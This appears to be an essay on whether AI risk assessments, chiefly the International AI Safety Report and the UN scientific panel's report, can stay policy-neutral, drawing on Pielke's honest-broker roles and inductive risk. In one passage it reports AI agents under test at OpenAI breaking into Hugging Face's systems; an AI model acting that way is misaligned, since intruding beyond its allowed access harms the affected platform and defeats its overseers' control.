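# Can an AI risk assessment stay policy-neutral while choosing which mitigations to describe?

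## AI risk assessments and their promise not to recommend policy

An AI risk assessment is a report that gathers evidence on what harm artificial intelligence could cause, how likely and how bad each harm would be, and often what people could do about it. AI companies write such reports about their own products. Two public series cover the whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments in Britain in 2023, and a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025 published its first report in July 2026. Both series mainly collect and weigh other people's research, and both promise not to tell governments what to do.

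Both reports cover remedies as well as risks, which makes that promise harder to keep. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is organized around three questions: what general-purpose AI (models that handle many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) can do, what new risks it poses, and what ways of managing those risks exist and how well they work. The last question takes up about fifty pages, more than a third of the main text. The much shorter *Preliminary Report* from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has three pages on management and governance and touches on remedies in other chapters.

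Both groups say their readers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, so a government may lock in measures that do not work if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for firm evidence. A list of risks alone would be little help to an official in that position, who also wants to know which measures are available.

### The International AI Safety Report

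The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. A team of just over thirty wrote the text, and most of the others advised or reviewed.

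Bengio has final responsibility for the text, and the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, to senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and companies. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build the systems being assessed. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto.

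More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of the advisory panel. The Australian Department of Industry names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as its nominee on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", according to the report's opening pages, and did not approve the text on behalf of their governments.

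It is harder to say who pays, because the opening pages list no donors, but the British government plainly supplies much of the support. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, run the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, and the Crown owns the copyright. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the first edition a "U.K. government report". But according to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, any individual writer, or even Bengio, who is responsible for it.

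The 2026 edition names 29 countries and three international organisations behind the advisory panel. They include China but not the United States, although the US Department of Commerce appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Their reason is unknown, and the department did not respond to a request for comment. They may have disliked the content, and may also have been following a wider US retreat from international agreements, since the country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

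The second explanation has some support. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI. But a report without recommendations is not a governance framework, so the plan does not fully explain the refusal either. Although the US government withdrew its backing, the report still drew on American expertise, with researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among its writers.

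### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel by resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not deal with military AI. No more than two members may share a nationality. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

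The panel first met on 3 March, and the United Nations (2026) released the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at a United Nations press briefing that the members had written it in about a month and a half. The first full report is to follow in 2027.

The panel claims the same "full discretion" over content that Bengio's writing team has, but its members decide by agreement. The text represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa said at the briefing that forty scientists who must agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She was talking about risks, but the same pressure presumably applies to remedies, so a measure that several members dislike is less likely to be included than one nobody objects to.

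No government approves the result, and the *FAQ* also rules out review or approval by the UN. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, contrasts the panel with the older Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that those countries wanted a limited link between governments and the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution also left the panel's working procedures undefined, so its members have to write them. On review by outside scientists, the *Preliminary Report* mentions only wider consultation with external experts as a future step.

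Governments agreed more readily on independence from the technology companies. Oweke doubts that they achieved it, since four of the forty members have their main job at a large American technology firm. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests.

The *Preliminary Report* names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although, according to Oweke, member states had not wanted to place it there. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on matters of substance.

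The two assessments have different sponsors, but some of the same people are involved in both. Bengio and at least two of the senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Where the two texts agree on which remedies deserve mention, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

### The promise and the reasons for it

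Bengio and colleagues write that their report "does not make specific policy recommendations" and that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The UN panel describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC had long used for its own work. It means that an assessment informs decisions without telling governments what to decide. The word "specific" in the first promise leaves room for general advice, while the UN's *FAQ* says without qualification that the panel will not "prescribe policy".

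At the July briefing, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera English asked the co-chairs why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before companies release them, which he called one of the most pressing issues in the field. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa conceded that this might "sound like a cop-out" but argued that a report that prescribes nothing is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Bengio added that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that was why the UN had left assessment to scientists and given governments a separate forum to argue over policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the following week.

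This argument is as much practical as principled, and the American refusal to sign the safety report bears on it. The report lost US backing even though it, too, made no specific recommendations. Nobody outside the US government knows why, so the episode does not refute Ressa, but it does show that avoiding recommendations does not guarantee acceptance.

The panel's promise not to recommend policy is not always clear in how its work is presented to the public. In September 2026 it issued its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue, about an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The United Nations' press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's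 news service turned this into a demand in a story that also ran on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). A quotation in a press release is not a finding, and most ministries would consider "stronger safeguards" too vague to count as a policy. Still, Lu's statement is phrased as advice, which the panel has said it does not give.

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, in the reports themselves. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's apparent bid for neutrality was itself political. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to the panel's choice of the Hugging Face incident as a first case.

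### Four terms

A *mitigation* is any measure taken to make a harm less likely or less severe. It can be technical, organisational or legal. In 2025, for example, several AI companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

A *model evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. In an uplift study, which is one kind of evaluation, researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and without one, for example with only an internet connection. An evaluation becomes part of a mitigation when someone delays or restricts a release because of the result, but it doesn't prevent harm by itself.

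A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. Compute thresholds are attractive because a regulator can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. However, they leave out the computation a model uses while answering, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers have lately drawn large gains from this computation.

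An *open-weight model*, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open release is not itself a mitigation, but discussions of mitigations often cover it because some mitigations, such as withdrawing a faulty model or monitoring for misuse, depend on the developer controlling all the copies.

### What a government gets to read

Ressa told the July briefing that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments "the evidence and the options" and leaves the prescribing to them. But someone had to choose which options to name, because the panel counts more than 40 existing types of governance instrument and its governance chapter is three pages long.

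In a small example from the chapter, the panel writes that AI developers, governments and scientists need a standing forum for discussion, and it calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option". The chapter does not describe the measure Elizondo asked about, an international body that would examine models before release. Nothing suggests that the members meant to promote one idea and suppress the other, and they may have found more to say about forums. But an official who reads the chapter will learn only about the forum.

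At the same briefing, Bengio said that many other people, including scholars and politicians, do make recommendations. He was talking about the concentration of power in AI companies, but it is a fair reply here too. A ministry with its own AI specialists can find whatever the panel left out. According to the panel, though, few countries have the experts they would need to judge the most capable models themselves, and even many rich ones do not. Their governments might act only on what they have read in the assessment, and the panel chose what to include.

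## The honest broker and the other roles an adviser can take

As Ressa describes it, the UN panel gives governments the evidence and the options without prescribing one. This closely matches a role that Roger Pielke, then a political scientist at the University of Colorado, had described almost twenty years earlier in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The book is about the choices scientists face when they advise people in power. In Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), Pielke recalls working as a student among ozone researchers, who complained that policymakers did not understand science. He then worked for a committee of the US Congress, where people said that scientists did not understand policy.

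### Two questions and four roles

Pielke derives the roles from two questions, one of which is how science relates to policy. In what he calls the linear model, scientists settle the facts, agreement on the facts leads to political agreement, and action follows. In the stakeholder model, policy-relevant science always involves some values, and the people who will use the knowledge should have a say in how scientists produce it.

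The other question is what role experts should play in a democracy. In the answer Pielke names after James Madison, interest groups compete, and a scientist who enters politics is one more competitor. He names the other answer after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought experts should work out the options so that others can choose among them. In her 2008 review of the book for American Scientist, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, thought "guided democracy" was a better name for Schattschneider's view.

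Each pair of answers gives one role.

| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: experts compete like any other group, or stay out | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: experts clarify choices for others | Science arbiter | Honest broker of policy alternatives |

Pielke illustrated the roles in an April 2007 column, later collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015). Al Gore had told Congress that parents of a feverish baby do what the doctor says. Pielke answered that a doctor can help in several ways. As a pure scientist, she never meets the parents but publishes a study showing that ibuprofen lowers fevers. As a science arbiter, she answers their question about how ibuprofen compares with acetaminophen. As an issue advocate, she hands them a packet and tells them to give it to the child. As an honest broker, she explains the possible treatments, including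 waiting, and what each might lead to.

The advocate tries to reduce the choice, often to a single option. The broker makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (the book, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*). Pielke often compares the broker to a travel website, which shows the available flights and lets the traveller pick one.

The best role for an adviser depends on how much people agree about values and how uncertain the science is. Pielke asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium with a tornado approaching. They all want to survive, so they need to know when and where it will strike. If the same people are debating whether their community should permit abortion, no discovery will make them agree. Pure scientists and arbiters are most useful in cases like the tornado, where people share values and the uncertainty is manageable. Where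 values clash or experts dispute the science, which Pielke thinks is true of most political issues, he calls for advocates and brokers. An expert then has to decide whether to narrow the range of options as an advocate or widen it as a broker.

Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles, although he doubts that anyone remains a pure scientist past the first weeks of graduate school. He doesn't object to advocates as such, but he thinks there are too many of them and too few brokers.

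### Should the company publish the weights?

Suppose a company has trained a powerful new model and wants to publish its weights, making it an open-weight model. A minister has to decide whether to allow this.

A pure scientist would not be in the room with the minister. She has published a paper on how easily users can remove the safety training from models of this kind, and the minister's staff may or may not find it.

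A science arbiter waits to be asked a factual question. If the minister asks whether the model helps a novice plan an attack more than an internet search does, he looks for uplift studies and reports the difference they found and its margin of error. If she asks whether the company should publish, he tells her that this is not a scientific question.

An issue advocate has already decided what the minister should do. Two advocates may both have the facts right and still give her opposite advice. One might tell her to refuse, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Another might tell her to agree, because universities and smaller countries will otherwise depend on a few foreign companies.

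An honest broker would give the minister a list of the company's options. The company could publish the model's weights now or only after outside testing, give them to vetted researchers, publish a smaller version, or keep the model on its own servers and sell access. The broker would explain who would benefit from each option, what could go wrong and whether anyone could reverse the decision later, without telling the minister which to choose.

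This is a case for advocates or brokers under Pielke's rule, because people disagree about how to weigh independence from large companies against the danger of misuse, and the evidence on misuse is incomplete. The case would be more like the tornado example if testers found that the model reliably guided beginners through making a pandemic virus. Almost everyone would then want the same outcome, and the minister might need only the arbiter's answer.

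The two AI assessments mix these roles. Reporting what models can do and how often safeguards fail is an arbiter's work. Describing ways to manage risk is closer to a broker's, and the promise not to make recommendations means stopping short of advocacy.

### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke mainly criticizes "stealth issue advocacy", in which an adviser narrows the choice as an advocate would, while claiming to be only a pure scientist or an arbiter.

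Pielke's favourite example of a missing condition is the common claim that, according to the IPCC, the world has to halve its emissions by 2030. The full statement is that if governments want a certain chance of keeping warming below 1.5 degrees, emissions have to fall by a certain amount. Politicians negotiated the 1.5-degree target rather than deriving it from a climate model. The equivalent in AI would be "testing shows that the company must not publish these weights", which leaves out a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Qinghua Lu's comment in the UN press release that "we" need new safeguards also leaves out its condition, although few people would object to the one most readers would assume.

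Pielke has been inconsistent about whether stealth advocacy requires intent. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010) he described scientists who claim to focus on science but are pursuing a political agenda. His example was Jane Lubchenco, who then ran the US government's ocean and weather agency. She told reporters the agency's role was to inform people about climate change, not to convince them of anything, but at the same briefing she spoke of an organised effort to confuse the public. Pielke thought she obviously did want to convince people and should have admitted it.

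Five years later, in *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), Pielke wrote that "the expert's intent really doesn't matter". Two members of the US National Academy of Sciences had told him that they only wanted to improve public understanding of their subject. Pielke thought this was naive. He argued that when an issue is so political that each side already claims that the science supports it, campaigners will use whatever an expert says. He counted the result as stealth advocacy.

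The later definition is too broad. If every statement that a campaigner can use counts as stealth advocacy, the term covers careful and dishonest advisers alike, and experts can avoid the label only by keeping quiet. But Pielke is right that advisers can narrow a choice without meaning to.

The law can make this happen. Jonathan Adler, reviewing the book for The New Atlantis, points to the US Clean Air Act. Once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, it has to regulate in the ways the law specifies, even if those are impractical. A scientist who answers only the factual question has then more or less chosen the policy. Money can have the same effect. Pielke asks how parents would regard a doctor's advice after learning that an ibuprofen maker had paid her $50,000. Such a doctor might sincerely believe in her advice. In an AI assessment, the most likely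 cause is that writers describe the safeguards they know best, and a ministry without its own specialists considers only those.

Pielke is also suspicious of experts who call themselves "science communicators" and say they only want a better public debate. He calls this a "fast track to stealth advocacy". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with Bengio from the day the second safety report came out, describes a similar hope among the report's writers, who want it to raise awareness and start serious conversations among policymakers. That is a warning sign by Pielke's 2015 standard, but by his 2010 standard it is harmless unless the writers are hiding a preference for a particular policy, and nothing in the interview suggests they are.

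### Objections to the broker

The broker in the example gave the minister five options. She could also have included making the company liable for whatever others do with the weights, or banning companies from training such models. She couldn't list every option, and the minister is less likely to choose one she leaves out. A travel website has the same problem, since someone decides which airlines to list and which flight to put at the top.

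Jasanoff writes that collecting and organising information already involves values, so it should be open to democratic scrutiny. Philosophers have a more exact version of this point, the argument from inductive risk, which concerns how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Bruce Smith, in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology), thinks an adviser with no institutional interest, agenda or prior values is "a unicorn", or at least has never been seen in Washington.

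Pielke concedes much of this. He calls the roles ideal types and says it is very hard for one person to be a broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. He would therefore give the job to a committee, preferably an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers. Brown's *Review of Roger S. Pielke, Jr., The Honest Broker* (2008), as quoted in Impact Analysis' *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009), explains that the book's brokers are usually interdisciplinary bodies because they need many perspectives to connect the science with the options. Brown's example is the former US Office of Technology Assessment.

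Smith has a good answer to this, which is that the IPCC is already a broad committee and Pielke still accuses it of stealth advocacy. If a panel that large can fail, having a committee is not enough. A column Pielke wrote in July 2007 suggests why a committee might fail. He mentions an investigation of a US drug approval committee, which found that whether members had taken drug company money predicted their opinions on a drug's safety. Members bring their interests to a committee, and on the UN panel these include the interests of the four members who work for technology firms.

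So the ideal depends on how the committee is chosen and run, which the book barely covers. A review in the journal *Policy Sciences* called the thin account of the broker the book's biggest shortcoming. Pielke (2009) posted extracts from the review on his blog, in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences*, and accepted the criticism as "well taken".

Even a perfect list would not satisfy Jasanoff, because she considers widening the choice a political aim. She thinks the public is sometimes better off when experts narrow it. In 1984 a British commission under Mary Warnock proposed allowing experiments on human embryos only up to 14 days old. People who disagreed deeply about embryos could accept that limit, and Jasanoff doubts that more options would have helped them. She also defends the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which Pielke thought climate scientists had supported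 too eagerly while neglecting other policies. Jasanoff replies that the treaty kept governments negotiating, which was a reason to support it whatever its flaws.

Officials can also find extra options unwelcome. In a 2011 column, Pielke describes ADAM, an €18 million EU-funded climate research project. ADAM held its first workshop for policymakers in January 2008, two days after the European Commission had published its climate package. The officials it was meant to reach showed little interest because they had already committed to a proposal and wanted material to defend it.

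Pielke defends widening the list of options on the grounds that new ones can break a deadlock, as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals did over the ozone layer and tradable permits did over acid rain. This is a good argument, but a political one. In 2005, when he urged science academies to offer new climate options, he also called the existing approach to cutting emissions "woefully inadequate". Someone who thought that approach was working would have had less reason to ask for alternatives. A broker can therefore be neutral among the options on the list and still take a side on whether to lengthen it.

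Gore also told Congress that nobody whose baby's crib is on fire stops to speculate that the baby might be flame retardant. Pielke accepts that a menu of options can be the wrong response in an emergency. Parents of a deathly ill child, for example, might ask the doctor to make every decision. In *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, the philosopher Betz (2010) thought Pielke was much too hard on climate scientists who raised the alarm, and called his charges against two of them "highly misguided".

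Experts disagree about whether AI is an emergency like the burning crib. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", and the published summary of his speech ends with a call to act now. Others think such warnings are exaggerated. Jasanoff observes that new knowledge can turn a dispute over values into something more like a tornado, so whether AI counts as an emergency may change. But in Pielke's example the parents hand the decision to the doctor, and no government has handed its decisions to either AI assessment. The assessments' members may be right to sound an alarm, but the mandate covers only the evidence for it.

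*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) argues that advisers should stop presenting themselves as neutral. Dotson borrows the idea of the "thoughtful partisan" from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Such an adviser admits to serving certain interests and values, then uses her expertise to find steps that opponents can accept. Dotson's model is an institute in Massachusetts that helps firms replace toxic chemicals with affordable alternatives. This approach works when the adviser can meet with the firms concerned. It suits an international assessment less well, because a panel that wants readers in both Washington and Beijing can hardly begin by declaring a side. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch stay closer to Pielke, describing the adviser as a map-maker who charts several routes and where they lead.

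### One person in several roles

Bengio holds more of these roles at once than most people. Besides leading both assessments, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Germany is also a donor to the UN panel. In the same September article, Bengio calls for guardrails on AI similar to those on nuclear arms. In October, Bengio (2026) published an appeal urging researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

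A few days later Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In July Bengio had told Elizondo that such recommendations were not the UN panel's role. He evidently had an opinion on international regulation, but he either kept it out of the panel's report or did not get it in.

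Pielke has little reason to object, because this is all done openly and he does the same. He has campaigned for a carbon tax and for reform of FIFA, football's governing body, while helping a committee of the US National Research Council with arbitration and brokering. When he testified to the Senate on extreme weather in 2013, he acted as a science arbiter and left out his opinions on a carbon tax. He says this took "discipline, restraint, and a healthy respect for the process".

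Open advocacy can help the listener. Congressional staff told Pielke that politicians prefer experts with a declared agenda, because they don't have to guess at a hidden one. At a conference in 2003, Smith asked two senior congressional staffers, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they consulted most often for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists know the subject and would be ruined if they gave out false information.

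Bengio separated his roles in a February 2026 interview with Transformer. The article notes twice that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. The first time, he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, as it had been with nuclear weapons. The second time, he was asked whether anyone would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, before AI transforms society. He replied, "I really don't know."

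Bengio's most important remark has no such label. He said that AI was advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". That may mean only that the decision belongs to governments, as Ressa also says. It may also mean that governments should step in because researchers and companies have fallen behind, which would be advice, though very general. Transformer used a version of the remark as its headline, above a line introducing Bengio as the report's chair, so few readers would have taken it for a private opinion.

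Pielke would not expect labels to solve this. He told the podcast that he has "long argued against the two hats sort of argument" because people cannot easily set aside their preferences and values, and that institutions and procedures exist to do it for them. This is in tension with his account of his own Senate testimony, in which he seems to have relied on self-control. Still, his argument is a reason to focus more on the rules of the two assessments than on their chair's conduct.

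On paper, the UN panel has the stronger check, because Bengio needs his fellow members' agreement there but has final responsibility for the safety report. But the UN panel still lacks many of its rules. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, Oweke explains, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare and approve reports. The AI panel's members have to write their own. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* says the first report also doesn't explain how members decide on content when they disagree, or how the panel manages members' interests.

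Salvaggio thinks Bengio's concern that AI could destroy humanity has shaped the panel's definition of AI. The definition's similarity to Bengio's views is weak evidence that he influenced it, since 39 other people worked on the report and his co-chair is known for exposing how online platforms spread disinformation. But the panel has not explained publicly how its members agreed on the wording, so outsiders cannot check whether he did.

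## What "policy-neutral" can mean, and the argument that it is impossible

Both assessments say they will not recommend policy, while Salvaggio thinks the UN panel's attempt to be neutral was itself political. These positions are compatible, because a text can be neutral in one sense but not another.

### Four kinds of neutrality

1. A text is *recommendation-free* if no sentence in it tells the reader to adopt or reject a policy.
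2. A text is *conditional* if every evaluation in it names the goal it depends on, in the form "if you want G, then X serves it better than Y".
3. A text is *even-handed* if the options that each main party to the dispute favours get comparable treatment, both in length and in how hard the writers look for faults.
4. A text is *non-steering* if reading it does not shift the reader towards any option.

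Here is an invented paragraph of the kind an assessment might contain:

> Regulators can impose duties on the developers of any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. If a government wants developers to know before training starts whether its rules will cover them, a compute threshold works better than one based on test results, because developers plan their computation in advance. The European Union already uses a compute threshold. These thresholds do not count the computation a model uses while answering questions.

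The paragraph is recommendation-free, since it never says that a government should do anything. It is also conditional, because the one comparison it makes includes the goal. Calling compute thresholds "a sensible first step" would still not be a recommendation, strictly speaking, but the paragraph would no longer be conditional, because "sensible" leaves out what the step is for. The UN panel's description of a UN-based forum as "one promising option" likewise leaves out what the option is promising for.

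The paragraph isn't even-handed. Suppose the dispute has three main parties. One favours compute thresholds, another wants duties to depend on what a model can do in tests, and the third would rather let victims sue under existing liability law. The paragraph gives compute thresholds nearly all the space, tests half a sentence, and liability nothing. The writer has also picked a goal that compute thresholds serve well. If the goal had been to catch the models that are most dangerous in use, reliable tests might have served it better. A text can therefore favour one side through its choice of conditions, even if every statement in it is properly conditional.

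The wording alone can't show whether the paragraph is non-steering. A researcher would have to ask officials what they thought of each option before and after reading it. Most would probably move a little towards compute thresholds. But fixing the imbalance wouldn't make the paragraph non-steering either. An official who learns that thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer may come to like them less, with good reason. An assessment that left everyone's preferences unchanged would have given readers no information that mattered to their decision.

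A weaker, more reasonable version of this standard is that a text should shift readers' views only as far as the evidence does, given their own goals. But someone applying it has to decide which evidence readers should see.

Bengio and colleagues call their discussion of risk-management practices "descriptive" and place policy recommendations outside its scope, but they don't promise to be even-handed. Ressa's argument that rival governments can all use a report without prescriptions depends on even-handedness too. A government may find a report unusable if its preferred policy is missing or gets one dismissive sentence, even if the report recommends nothing.

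Readers can also find recommendations where the writers intended none. A heading in the executive summary of the 2026 safety report reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", which is a comparison that names its goal, robustness. But IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from a sustainable-development institute, says the report "recommends layering multiple approaches". Bengio and colleagues also list measures that help societies absorb shocks, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, and the same item says the report calls for them. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, from a project on digital governance, says that according to the report layered safeguards "will be necessary", then says in the next sentence that the report proposes no specific policies.

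These two summaries are weak evidence of steering, because any summary of a long text leaves things out, and neither one shows that its writer's own opinion changed. But they do show that the report's promise to make no recommendations can be lost in a summary, and some officials will probably read only the summaries.

### The selection argument

The argument that neutrality is impossible has three premises and a conclusion:

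1. An assessment has to select which options to describe.
2. Nobody can select without a standard of what is important.
3. A standard of importance rests on values.
4. So no assessment that selects is value-free.

The first premise is hard to deny. The UN panel counted far more governance instruments than its short chapter could describe. A longer chapter would reduce the problem but not remove it. Writers who tried to list everything would still have to decide whether thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are two options or one, and they would miss any option nobody had yet proposed.

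The second premise holds for any assessment that tries to be useful, though one could challenge it with a lottery. The panel could have drawn ten of its instruments at random, without judging any of them more important than the rest. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) makes a similar point about a different argument: if a scientist settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, it isn't obvious which values she has adopted. But somebody would have had to compile the list for the lottery and decide that everything on it deserved an equal chance, and no ministry would want the result.

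Writers of assessments are most likely to resist the third premise, because their standards can sound purely scientific. Bengio and colleagues restrict their 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They therefore dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. They reason that policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, can deal with the broader concerns.

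Poor understanding of a topic can't be the only reason to cover it. Researchers do not fully understand why language models overuse certain phrases, but governments don't need a chapter on that. Emerging risks are worth a chapter because some of them, in the executive summary's words, "could be severe". That is a judgment about which harms matter most, and a woman who loses a job because of a biased screening program might call that severe too. The writers can reasonably reply that they cannot cover everything and that they disclosed the change of scope, and the division of labour with the UN panel makes sense. But they still needed values to decide what to keep.

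Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that advisers need moral, political or economic values to decide which questions are significant, but thinks that such choices belong to society and not to its advisers. He therefore proposes that advisers state the values as separate premises, or treat them as part of a commission, without endorsing them. They can then develop several policy packages for different social goals.

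Bengio's team can partly claim such a commission. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 emphasised safety risks at the frontier of AI, but their declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The team shortened the governments' list for the 2026 edition after what Bengio calls "extensive consultation".

So the argument is sound, at least for assessments that try to be useful. But it may not show that policy-neutrality is impossible, because "value-free" is not one of the four kinds of neutrality.

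A report can be recommendation-free even if its writers chose every topic for political reasons. The conclusion is also consistent with conditional neutrality, because a statement such as "if you want G, X serves it better than Y" does not endorse G, even though the writers' values led them to write about G.

Writers can still be even-handed to a limited extent. They can give comparable treatment to the parties they have identified, but they have to decide which parties count as main ones. If one small campaign group wants to ban all AI training, for example, they have to decide whether its proposal gets as much space as compute thresholds. They can't settle this by being even-handed, because they have to choose the main parties before they can treat them comparably.

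The argument rules out non-steering once we add the premise that readers are more likely to choose an option they have read about. This premise is most plausible for a ministry without its own specialists. Neither assessment promises this kind of neutrality, and losing it matters little because an informative text is bound to influence some readers anyway.

Philosophers of science have long known the selection argument, and most have thought it harmless. Rudner (1953) sets it aside as too weak in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. The usual reply in his day was that a scientist chooses a problem before the scientific work begins, so values in the choice need not affect the result. A biologist may study malaria instead of baldness because malaria kills people, but that does not bias what she finds out about the parasite. Betz agrees that science can still be value-free if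 values settle only the research question.

This reply is less convincing for an assessment of policy options. The biologist's reader wants to know about the parasite and doesn't care why the biologist chose it. But an official reading a chapter on ways to manage AI risk wants to know what the options are, so the selection is part of the answer. Unless the writers warn her otherwise, she will assume that nothing important is missing. The writers are therefore making that claim implicitly, and if it is false, she could overlook a measure that would have worked.

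### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner makes a stronger argument than the one about selection, and it concerns the findings themselves. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

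*Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Douglas thinks a scientist must consider the harm an error would do when she decides how much evidence to require, but may not treat her wish that a drug is safe as evidence of its safety.

Suppose someone writing a risk assessment has to decide whether to say that a safeguard "works". The safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons, and p is the probability that determined users can break it.

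The writers can make two mistakes. If they say the filter is unsafe when it works, they raise a false alarm, with cost Cf. A company might hold back a useful model for months because of it. If they say the filter works when users can break it, they have missed the danger, with cost Cm. Assume that correct statements cost nothing. Calling the filter unsafe then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, and saying that it works has an expected cost of p × Cm. It is worth announcing the danger when the first amount is smaller, which happens when

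p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

To see how much evidence this requires, suppose the filter is as likely to be breakable as not before testing. Expert teams then attack it one after another, and if it is breakable, each team independently has a 50% chance of breaking it. After n teams have failed, the probability that the filter is breakable is 1/(2^n + 1).

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | The writers can say "works" if p is below | Failed attacks needed |
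|---|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 25% | 2 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 4 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 7 |

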